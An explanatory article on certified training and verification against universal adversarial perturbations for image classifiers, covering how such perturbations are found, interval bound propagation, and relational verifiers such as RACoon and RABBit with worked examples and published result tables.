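# Certified training against universal adversarial perturbations: scale, perturbation size, architecture and practical use

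## What is an input-agnostic perturbation, and what does certifying against it mean?

An input-agnostic perturbation, or universal perturbation, is one small change that an attacker adds to every input of a neural network and that makes the network misclassify a large share of them. Most research concerns images, where the change is a faint pattern laid over each picture. Certified training trains a network so that a separate program, called a verifier, can then prove a limit on the harm that perturbations do. Before 2024, certified training dealt with attackers who design a new change for each image. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, introduced CITRUS, which they describe as the first such method for a single shared change. They tested it on small images, mostly with a seven-layer network. It is still an open question whether the approach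 can work for larger perturbations, larger datasets and other kinds of network.

### Classifiers and the bound ε

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin against a wrong class is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score, and the prediction is correct when every margin is positive.

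*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with finding in 2013 that carefully crafted, almost invisible changes to an image's pixels can fool a deep network. The size of these changes must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace the whole image. Most certification work uses the l∞ bound, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, each pixel may move up or down by at most 8 grey levels. A perturbation δ has one number per pixel, and the allowed perturbations form a box that extends from −ε to +ε along each pixel's axis.

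With per-input perturbations, an attacker picks a new δ from this box for each image. This requires a new computation every time and, as *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) points out, knowledge of the exact image. An attacker computes a universal perturbation only once, and it then works on images the attacker has never seen. This suits physical attacks such as a sticker on a camera lens.

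### The discovery of universal perturbations

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2017) showed that such changes exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. Its algorithm starts with no change and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding the current change doesn't alter an image's predicted label, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that does, adds it to the shared change, and brings the result back within the size limit. It repeats this until the shared change fools the classifier on a target share of the images.

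The perturbations, computed from 10,000 training images with an l∞ limit of 10 grey levels, changed the label of 93.7% of the ImageNet validation images for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, and between 77% and 79% for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. None of the validation images were used to compute the perturbations. These figures describe undefended networks that are now about a decade old. They are also fooling rates, which count every changed label whether or not the original label was right. Researchers working on certification mostly measure accuracy under attack instead.

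The same paper reported that 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, were enough to compute a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. A perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than 53% of images. Further training on images that carried universal perturbations did little to protect VGG-F. A newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images, and after a second round of this training the rate was 80.0%.

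Researchers have since extended the idea beyond image classification. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists object detection and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of a scene) as other applications, and *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks that decode radio signals.

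A universal perturbation has to be larger than a per-input one. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that attacks on ImageNet networks used ε = 10 grey levels for universal perturbations, while ε = 2 was often enough to do considerable damage when the attacker could tailor the change to each image. A defence against universal perturbations therefore has to cover a bigger box, which matters for scale.

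### Why one pattern works on many images

The usual explanation is geometric. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest score, and the smallest perturbation that moves an image to that surface meets it at a right angle. If these perturbations pointed in unrelated directions for different images, no single perturbation applied to all of them could do much better than random noise.

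Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this on CaffeNet. Random vectors with a Euclidean length of 2,000 fooled the network on 10% of images, while a universal perturbation of the same length fooled it on 85%. They estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. They then collected the shortest pushes for many images, scaled each to length one, and made them the columns of a matrix. From the matrix's singular values, they found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the collection. A random vector drawn from the leading 100 directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of a fresh set of images. So the boundaries near different images do have related orientations, but picking at random among the shared directions recovers less than half of the universal perturbation's effect.

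In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved theorems based on this observation and found that leaning was only part of the explanation. If the boundary near each image is flat and the shortest pushes lie almost entirely within m directions, then there is a vector v, with length of order √m, that changes the label of most images when it is either added or subtracted. Random noise needs a length of order √d, where d is the number of pixels, so v is much shorter when m is much smaller than d. But the theorem lets the attacker choose the sign for each image, which a universal perturbation does not allow. For deep networks, m also turned out to be too large to explain how small the real perturbations are.

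They attribute the gap to curvature. If the boundary bends towards the images along directions that many images share, one fixed vector of length about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ fools the network on most of them, where κ measures how sharply the boundary bends and m is now the number of shared curved directions. They tested this on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 100 images to find the directions with the highest average curvature, and random vectors from the subspace spanned by those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2016 algorithm reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images.

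*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) argues for a rival explanation, in which a universal perturbation contains its own features, independent of the image it is added to, so the network responds to it much as it would to an object. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the evidence is that the network's scores for a perturbed image correlate strongly with its scores for the perturbation and only weakly with its scores for the clean image. The two explanations can both be true, and a proof of robustness doesn't depend on either, because it has to cover every δ in the box.

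### Two objectives and the inequality between them

Let L be a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and let E stand for the average over images x with their correct labels y. A defender who worries about per-input perturbations wants to make this quantity small:

Per-input risk = E [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

A defender who worries about universal perturbations wants to make this one small:

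Universal risk = max over δ of E [ L(f(x + δ), y) ]

In both lines, f is the network and δ ranges over the same box. The lines differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. Per-input risk is the average of each image's worst loss, while universal risk is the largest average loss that a single δ can cause.

Universal risk never exceeds per-input risk. For any single δ in the box, the loss on each image is at most the loss from that image's own worst perturbation, so the average loss under δ is at most the average of the worst losses. This is true of every δ, including the most harmful one. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves this and also that universal risk is at least the ordinary risk on unperturbed images. It also covers the case where the attacker must use one δ for each group of s images. The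 risk then equals per-input risk at s = 1, never rises when s doubles, and never drops below universal risk. The order reverses for accuracies, so clean accuracy is the highest and per-input accuracy the lowest.

A small example shows how far apart per-input and universal robust accuracy can be. Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of a number x, and the data are +0.5, labeled "positive", and −0.5, labeled "negative". Both predictions are correct without perturbation. With ε = 1, a per-input attacker can add δ = −1 to the first input and δ = +1 to the second, which makes both predictions wrong, so per-input robust accuracy is 0. A universal attacker must use the same δ for both inputs. Counting a tie at zero as an error, the positive input is misclassified only if δ ≤ −0.5, and the negative input only if δ ≥ +0.5. No δ satisfies both conditions, so the attacker can cause at most one error,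 and worst-case universal accuracy is 1/2.

The margins also show this. The margin is 0.5 + δ on the positive input and 0.5 − δ on the negative input. These add up to 1 for every δ, so they cannot both be zero or less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues remark more generally in their 2017 analysis that a single vector can fool a linear classifier with two balanced classes on only half of the points, because pushing one class across the boundary pushes the other away from it.

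The inequality means that a real network robust to per-input perturbations is also robust to universal perturbations at the same ε. Universal robustness doesn't require per-input robustness, however, and training for the latter can lower accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 grey levels. Training against per-input perturbations gave 87.25% accuracy on clean images and 86.1% under a universal attack, while training against universal perturbations gave 93.50% and 91.8%. An undefended network scored 95.2% and 9.2%.

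The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and it has no upper limit. A universal attacker who maximises average cross-entropy may therefore find a δ that makes the network extremely wrong on a few images but has little effect on the rest. Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues both cap the loss per image for this reason. Mummadi and colleagues set the cap at −log 0.2, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 0.2. Accuracy doesn't have this problem because it counts each image only as right or wrong.

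### Attack and proof

For a realistic network nobody can compute either maximum exactly in reasonable time, so researchers close in on it from two sides.

An attack searches the box for a harmful δ. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box, takes repeated steps in a direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the edge whenever a step leaves the box. Any failure PGD finds is real, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst loss in the box. If PGD finds no failure, a harmful δ may still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives an example with an image of the digit eight. After 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that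 the network classified as a "two".

A verifier computes an upper limit on the worst loss or a lower limit on the margin. If the lower limit on every margin is positive over the whole box, the verifier has certified the image, which means that no allowed perturbation can change the network's answer, whatever attack produces it. Certified universal accuracy is a proved lower limit on the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the worst single δ applied to all of them.

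When a verifier fails to certify a network, either the network is vulnerable or the verifier's bound was too loose to prove that it isn't. Exact verifiers can determine which, but they can take exponentially long. Gowal and colleagues ran theirs for up to ten minutes per image, then tried a faster approximation, and counted the image as an error if neither method produced an answer.

Training methods divide in the same way. Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images and trains the network on the attacked versions. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulated this as a saddle-point problem, in which the inner step maximises the loss over possible attacks and the outer step minimises that maximum over the network's weights. Certified training replaces the attack with a verifier's upper bound on the loss and trains the network to lower that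 bound. Xu and Singh describe adversarial training as under-approximating the inner maximum and certified training as over-approximating it.

Measured accuracy under attack can be far higher than certified accuracy. One version of Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training reached 91.6% measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a universal attack at ε = 8/255. When Xu and Singh ran a verifier on networks of this kind, they could certify only 0.87% accuracy, and 0.0% for standard per-input adversarial training. The verifier isn't exact, so the true worst-case accuracy may be far higher than it can prove. The comparison is also rough, because the certified figure averages the worst case over groups of five images, and a perturbation made for five images can do more damage than one made for a whole test set. Still, adversarial training gives almost no guarantee, even when it holds up well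 against known attacks.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which CITRUS builds on, is the simplest way to compute a limit. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel and propagates both through the network layer by layer. In a layer that computes weighted sums, with weights W and offsets b, IBP describes each interval by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. IBP applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the lower and upper limits separately.

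Suppose a network has two input pixels and two neurons. The pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the score of the correct class A, and the other computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the score of the wrong class B. Without perturbation, the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.4.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
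| x₂ | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| Score of A | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 1.10 |
| Score of B | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Lowest margin according to IBP | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 |
| True lowest margin | 0.30 | 0.10 |

At ε = 0.05 the IBP limit is positive, so the network is provably right for every allowed change. At ε = 0.15 the limit is negative and IBP cannot certify the answer, although the network is still right everywhere in the box. x₁ cancels in the true margin, which is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. But IBP combines the lowest score of A, which needs x₁ at its minimum, with the highest score of B, which needs x₁ at its maximum, and no image has both. As a result, IBP can certify this network only up to half the ε at which its answer can first be wrong.

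The simplest example of the same defect is a network that computes x − x, which is always 0. If x lies between c − ε and c + ε, IBP subtracts the largest possible x from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, and returns the interval from −2ε to +2ε. IBP stores only two endpoints for each quantity and no record of where the quantity came from, so terms that should cancel widen the interval instead. In a deep network, the error can grow with every layer.

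To train with IBP, one feeds its limits into the loss. Write uᵢ for the upper limit on the score of a wrong class i and l for the lower limit on the score of the correct class. The IBP loss, in the form Xu and Singh use, is

L_IBP = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes i of exp(uᵢ − l))

The IBP loss is ordinary cross-entropy computed on the worst scores that the intervals allow. In the two-neuron network, it is 0.60 at ε = 0.05 and 0.80 at ε = 0.15, while the true worst losses are 0.55 and 0.64. Because the IBP loss is never below the true worst loss, reducing it lowers an upper bound on the true worst loss.

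Gowal and colleagues made training on this crude limit work by mixing the IBP loss with the ordinary loss and raising ε slowly from zero. Computing the intervals takes only about two extra passes through the network. They also found that the limits become fairly tight, because training avoids weights for which they would be loose. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP alone showed that the trained network's per-input error was at most 68.44%, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered this bound only to 67.96%. At ε = 2/255 the gap was wider, 55.88% against 49.98%. Avoiding weights with loose limits also excludes networks that would have been more accurate on clean images, and Xu and Singh name the loss of clean accuracy as a main weakness of existing certified training.

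A verifier that bounds each image separately also ignores the constraint that all the images share one universal perturbation. In the sign classifier example, IBP gives each input a margin between −0.5 and 1.5. Both intervals are exact, but a verifier that has only these intervals must allow for both margins being −0.5 at once, so it certifies an accuracy of 0 when the true worst-case accuracy is 1/2. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to per-image verification in general. A relational verifier, which reasons about several images together, can use the fact that the two margins always add up to 1.

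## How is robustness to a shared perturbation proved?

Zeng and colleagues built a relational verifier that keeps the shared δ as a variable. They describe it as the first for universal perturbations. It bounds each margin from below by a linear function of δ, then searches the box for the δ that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds. Three 2024 verifiers, RaVeN, RACoon and RABBit, tighten the bounds.

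### A linear bound on every margin

Take n images and add the same δ to all of them. Write mᵢⱼ(δ) for the margin of image i against wrong class j. Finding the worst-case accuracy on these images exactly is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even for one image and a small ReLU network. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace each margin with a simpler function that never exceeds it:

mᵢⱼ(δ) ≥ aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ for every δ in the box

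Here aᵢⱼ contains one slope per pixel and bᵢⱼ is a single number. Wherever the right-hand side is positive, the margin is positive too.

Layers that compute weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. Let z be the input of a ReLU. If z is never negative in the box, the output is z, and if z is never positive, the output is 0. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU lies above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1, and below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its two endpoints. The verifier uses the lower line where the ReLU raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces the margin.

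For the two-neuron network from the section on IBP, the linear bound is exact at ε = 0.15 because the inputs of both ReLUs stay positive. The margin is 0.4 + 2δ₂, where δ₂ is the change to the second pixel, so its lowest value in the box is 0.1. IBP gave a lower bound of −0.20. The linear bound is tighter because it keeps track of which pixel each term came from, which lets terms from the same pixel cancel.

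Per-input verifiers also compute linear bounds, but they immediately reduce each one to its minimum over the box. The minimum of a · δ + b is b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, and it occurs when every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its slope. The δ that gives the minimum can differ between images, but the verifier discards it and keeps only the number. Per-input bounds certify neither input of the sign classifier because the margins 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ both have a minimum of −0.5, even though these minima occur at opposite ends of the box.

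### The mixed-integer program

Zeng and colleagues keep all the bounds as functions of one δ and put them into an optimisation problem. Let τ be a constant larger than any value the bounds can take. The problem is to

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ

over every δ in the box and every choice of 0 or 1 for the variables qᵢ and sᵢⱼ, subject to three constraints:

- **Hardest class:** Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1 for each image i.
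- **Ordering:** (aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ)sᵢⱼ − τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) ≤ aᵢₖ · δ + bᵢₖ for each image i and all wrong classes j and k.
- **Certification:** −τ(1 − qᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ)sᵢⱼ ≤ τqᵢ for each image i.

The variable sᵢⱼ marks the wrong class that comes closest to beating the correct one. When sᵢⱼ = 1, the ordering constraint requires class j to have the lowest bound of all the wrong classes; when sᵢⱼ = 0, its left-hand side is −τ, so it holds automatically. The sum in the certification constraint is therefore the lowest bound for image i.

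The variable qᵢ records whether the bounds prove image i correct under this δ. The lowest bound must be at least zero if qᵢ = 1 and at most zero if qᵢ = 0. If it is exactly zero, both values are allowed, and the solver takes qᵢ = 0 because it is minimising, so the image counts as uncertified. A standard substitution turns the products of sᵢⱼ and δ into linear constraints.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, in which δ varies continuously and the other variables are integers. Zeng and colleagues solve it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of integer variables, which here depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network. An exact encoding would be much larger, since it can need an integer variable for every ReLU on every image, according to *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*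 (Banerjee and Singh, 2024).

For the sign classifier the program is small enough to solve by hand. Each input has one wrong class, so the variables sᵢⱼ all equal 1 and the ordering constraint has no effect. The bounds are the margins themselves, and τ = 1.5 is large enough. What remains is to minimise (q₁ + q₂)/2 subject to

−1.5(1 − q₁) ≤ 0.5 + δ ≤ 1.5q₁

−1.5(1 − q₂) ≤ 0.5 − δ ≤ 1.5q₂

−1 ≤ δ ≤ 1

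| q₁ | q₂ | Values of δ that satisfy the constraints | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none: δ would have to be at most −0.5 and at least 0.5 | – |
| 0 | 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 |

The minimum is 1/2, which is the true worst-case accuracy. Minimising the two bounds separately gave 0.

The solver finds the exact optimum for the linear bounds it receives, so any remaining error comes from those bounds. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, certifying against a shared δ raised the certified share by at most about 13 percentage points over per-input certification, and in some settings neither method certified anything.

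### RaVeN: differences between runs

Zeng and colleagues' program connects the images only at the input, through δ, and bounds each run of the network separately. RaVeN, introduced in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024), also tracks how the runs differ at every layer.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism for two runs. In a layer of weighted sums, the offsets cancel, so the difference between the two runs' outputs is the weighted sum of the differences between their inputs. For a ReLU, let Δ be the difference between its inputs in the two runs. If Δ can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then the difference between the two ReLU outputs lies between l(u − Δ)/(u − l) and u(Δ − l)/(u − l). RaVeN also uses information about each run.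 For example, if the ReLU's input is negative in both runs, both outputs are 0 and so is their difference.

This is especially useful when the perturbation is shared, because δ cancels in (x₁ + δ) − (x₂ + δ) = x₁ − x₂. The verifier can therefore compute the differences at the first layer exactly, however large ε is. They become uncertain only when they pass through the first ReLUs.

Here is a case where following the differences helps. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and suppose that the margins are

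image 1: ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.1

image 2: 0.2 − ReLU(δ + 0.2)

The network misclassifies image 1 when δ ≤ −0.4 and image 2 when δ ≥ 0, so no δ fools it on both. Lower bounds on the margins that are linear in δ cannot prove this, because the bounds, α(δ + 0.5) − 0.1 for image 1 and −0.4 − 0.6δ for image 2, both equal −0.1 at δ = −0.5, whatever the slope α. But the ReLU input for image 1 is always exactly 0.3 larger than the one for image 2, so its ReLU output is never smaller. The margins therefore add up to at least 0.1 and cannot both be zero or less.

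In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh call RaVeN significantly more precise than Zeng and colleagues' method, but point out that it needs a lot of computation because it has to handle linear constraints at every layer and across all the runs. They compared their own verifier with RaVeN only on groups of five images, and used groups of 50 for the other methods.

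### RACoon: bounds tuned together

RACoon, Banerjee and Singh's verifier, goes back to linear bounds in δ but chooses them better. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid linear lower bound for a ReLU, so a verifier can choose the slopes that help most. Zeng and colleagues fix the slopes in advance, and earlier per-input verifiers tune them separately for each image. RACoon tunes them for several images at once to try to prove that there is no common perturbation, meaning a single δ that fools the network on all of them.

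Give each image i a weight λᵢ of at least zero, with the weights adding up to 1. If the weighted average of the bounds is positive at every δ in the box, then at least one bound is positive at every δ, and no common perturbation exists. With one wrong class per image, the lowest value of the weighted average has a simple formula:

G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε Σₚ |Σᵢ λᵢaᵢₚ|

where aᵢₚ is the slope of image i's bound at pixel p. The formula adds the slopes of different images before taking the absolute value, so slopes that point in opposite directions cancel. In the sign classifier, with a weight of 1/2 on each input, the slopes 1 and −1 cancel completely and G = 0.5. Separate minimisation gave −0.5 for each input.

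RACoon raises G by gradient ascent over the weights and the slopes together. Any positive value of G is a valid proof, even if the ascent has not reached the maximum. Putting all the weight on one image gives that image's own bound, so the maximum of G is at least as high as the best separate bound.

Tuning each image's slope separately can make certification fail. Suppose the margins are ReLU(0.5 + δ) − 0.2 and ReLU(0.5 − δ) − 0.2, with δ again between −1 and 1. The bound for the first image is α(0.5 + δ) − 0.2, and its lowest value is −0.2 − 0.5α. A verifier that maximizes this value picks α = 0, which gives a flat bound of −0.2. It does the same for the second image. Both bounds are then negative for every δ, so the mixed-integer program can certify nothing. If the two images instead have equal weights and the same slope, G is 0.5α − 0.2, which is lowest at α = 0 and reaches 0.3 at α =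 1.

Banerjee and Singh saw this effect in real networks. They tested pairs of random images on four small networks, two trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and two on CIFAR-10. Joint tuning proved in all four cases that no common perturbation exists. Separate tuning failed in all four, even when they placed the separately tuned bounds in a linear program with a shared δ.

A group of 20 images has more than a million subsets, so RACoon cannot tune bounds for every subset. It first removes the images that a per-input verifier can certify, which does not weaken the result because the network classifies those images correctly under every δ. From the remaining images, it takes the ones that came closest to certification, at most about ten, and tunes the bounds for small subsets of them. It then passes the results to a mixed-integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues.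 Banerjee and Singh prove that RACoon never certifies less than Zeng and colleagues' method.

They tested it on ten random groups per network, with 20 images in each MNIST group and 10 in each CIFAR-10 group. The table gives nine of their 14 settings. ConvSmall and ConvBig are standard convolutional networks in verification research, with four and seven layers in Zeng and colleagues' versions. IBPSmall is another small network. DiffAI and COLT are certified training methods, like IBP. For MNIST, ε is on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so 0.1 equals 25.5 grey levels.

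| Network | Training | ε | Per-input verifier | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% (2.7 s) | 54.0% (5.2 s) |
| MNIST IBPSmall | IBP | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% (1.0 s) | 89.0% (2.0 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% (1.0 s) | 85.5% (2.7 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% (2.2 s) | 91.5% (7.6 s) |
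| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | standard | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% (3.5 s) | 58.0% (7.2 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | adversarial | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% (1.6 s) | 29.0% (5.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% (3.4 s) | 25.0% (11.9 s) |
| CIFAR-10 IBPSmall | IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% (2.8 s) | 39.0% (6.8 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.0% (2.5 s) | 30.0% (7.1 s) |

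In all 14 settings, RACoon certified more than Zeng and colleagues' method, by 3 to 22 percentage points, and took at most 12 seconds per group. The small gains are uncertain because each CIFAR-10 figure comes from ten groups of ten images, so a three-point gain is only three images. The large gains are less likely to be due to chance. For the IBP-trained network at 6/255, adding a shared δ to fixed bounds gained nothing, while tuning the bounds together more than doubled the certified share.

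The same methods can bound other kinds of damage from a shared perturbation. Banerjee and Singh bounded how many digits a network could misread in a string of 20 images of zeros and ones if every image were distorted in the same way, as a faulty scanner might do. For one IBP-trained network at ε = 0.30, Zeng and colleagues' method showed that the network would misread at most 11 digits on average. RACoon lowered this bound to 3.

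### RABBit: splitting the ReLUs

RACoon's lines still only approximate a ReLU whose input can have either sign. The usual remedy is branch and bound. The verifier splits one of these ReLUs into two cases, "input at least zero" and "input at most zero", and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. If the verifier can prove the property in both cases, the property holds. Otherwise, it splits another ReLU. The number of cases can double with every split, so verifiers choose carefully which ReLUs to split. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses branch and bound on one image at a time.

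In RABBit (NeurIPS 2024), Suresh and colleagues extended branch and bound to several images. One of the two procedures it combines, strong bounding, makes a copy of the network for each image in a subset and splits ReLUs across all the copies. For each resulting case, it maximises a version of G with extra variables for the conditions that the splits impose. If G is at least zero in every case, the images have no common perturbation.

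Strong bounding uses up its cases quickly because each case sets conditions on all the images at once. If the verifier has time for m cases in total and there are n images, each image gets about m^(1/n) distinct cases, compared with m/n when the verifier splits each image separately. With 1,024 cases and two images, each image gets 32 distinct cases instead of 512.

The other procedure, strong branching, therefore splits each image separately. It fixes the slopes a that RACoon has tuned and uses branch and bound to raise only the constant b. The slopes were tuned jointly across the images, so fixing them preserves the relation between the images. The number of linear bounds also stays the same, which keeps the mixed-integer program small.

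That program then receives the improved constants. For every subset of images that strong bounding has shown to have no common perturbation, it also receives a constraint that the subset's variables qᵢ must add up to at least 1. These constraints are stronger in combination. If RABBit has shown for three images that no pair has a common perturbation, then any δ can fool the network on at most one of them, so RABBit certifies an accuracy of two out of three.

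Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on ten groups of 50 images per network and gave every verifier up to 50 minutes per group. They left out images that the network misclassified without any perturbation, so their percentages are shares of the correctly classified images and would be lower as shares of all images. In the table, SABR is a certified training method for per-input perturbations, and the column for per-input verifiers gives the best result from five such verifiers.

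| Network | Training | ε | Best per-input verifier | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | standard | 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | SABR | 2/255 | 80.0% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | CITRUS | 2/255 | 79.6% | 77.0% | 78.8% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 2/255 | 61.6% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
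| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | DiffAI | 5/255 | 55.0% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | standard | 0.07 | 84.2% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.13 | 77.0% | 57.2% | 58.4% | 80.0% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | SABR | 0.15 | 60.2% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 63.4% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | CITRUS | 0.15 | 73.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 74.6% |

In every row, the best per-input verifier certifies more than RACoon, although it does not use the constraint that the images share δ. The difference is 28 points on the MNIST network trained with CITRUS. Much of RABBit's advantage over RACoon must therefore come from splitting ReLUs. RABBit's lead over the best per-input verifier, which ranges from 0.6 to 4.8 points, is a better estimate of what it gains by analyzing the images together. The smallest lead, 0.6 points, amounts to three of the 500 image tests per network.

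The comparison disadvantages RACoon, which doesn't use all the time available. The branch-and-bound verifiers could run for 50 minutes, but in Banerjee and Singh's own tests RACoon took less than 16 seconds for groups of up to 50 MNIST images and less than 25 seconds for groups of up to 25 CIFAR-10 images. RABBit stayed ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout the time plotted on the three small CIFAR-10 networks for which Suresh and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against time.

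The certified share also depends on the verifier. For the MNIST network trained with CITRUS, it ranges from 28.8% under the simplest verifier in the study to 74.6% under RABBit, with the same weights and ε. Two training methods are therefore comparable only when the same verifier has checked both.

### What a failed proof means

All four of these verifiers are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, but they are incomplete, so they can fail to prove a true one. Zeng and colleagues' program is exact only for the linear bounds it is given, and RaVeN's and RACoon's bounds are also approximations. RABBit removes some of the approximation by splitting ReLUs, but Suresh and colleagues state that it can still miss properties that hold. Per-input verifiers that are complete for single images are also incomplete here, because they don't account for δ being shared.

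A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists, but the mixed-integer program's solution contains a specific δ, which is a candidate attack. One can add this δ to the images and run the network. Any mistakes are real, and the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. If it equals the certified accuracy, the worst case is known exactly. In the RaVeN example, linear bounds certify neither image at δ = −0.5, but running the network there shows that image 2 is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.2, so the failure to certify that image comes from the bounds.

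Fukuda and colleagues later proposed SABRE, a branch-and-bound verifier that splits on the sign of the difference between two runs at a neuron, whereas RABBit splits on the sign of a neuron's input in a single run. In a small worked example, splitting on a neuron's input limited the difference between two outputs to between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a difference raised the lower limit to −0.067. They report that on 817 verification problems, SABRE solved more problems and was faster than methods that split individual neurons. SABRE is also incomplete, because fixing the sign of a difference doesn't make either ReLU linear.

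These problems concerned a different property, global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs in a region to produce similar outputs. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that RABBit may lose precision by splitting individual neurons, but they did not test SABRE on universal perturbations. Splitting on differences could help less there, because under a shared perturbation the differences at the first layer are constants with known signs, so these splits can only help from the second layer onwards.

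## What does a certificate on small groups of images say about new images?

A verifier certifies a fixed set of images, but a universal perturbation can also affect new images. The certified accuracies that Xu and Singh report for CITRUS come from groups of only five images. Counting errors is enough to extend these results to the whole test set, but extending them to new images requires statistics and an assumption about where those images come from.

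### From groups of five to a test set

Ideally, a verifier would bound how much a single δ can lower accuracy across all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Xu and Singh call this infeasible, since the mixed-integer program would need 100,000 integer variables, compared with 50 for five images. They therefore split the test set into groups of five, which is also their batch size in training. For each group, RACoon computes a lower bound on accuracy under the δ that is worst for those five images. Xu and Singh report the average of these bounds, which they call certified average UAP (universal adversarial perturbation) accuracy.

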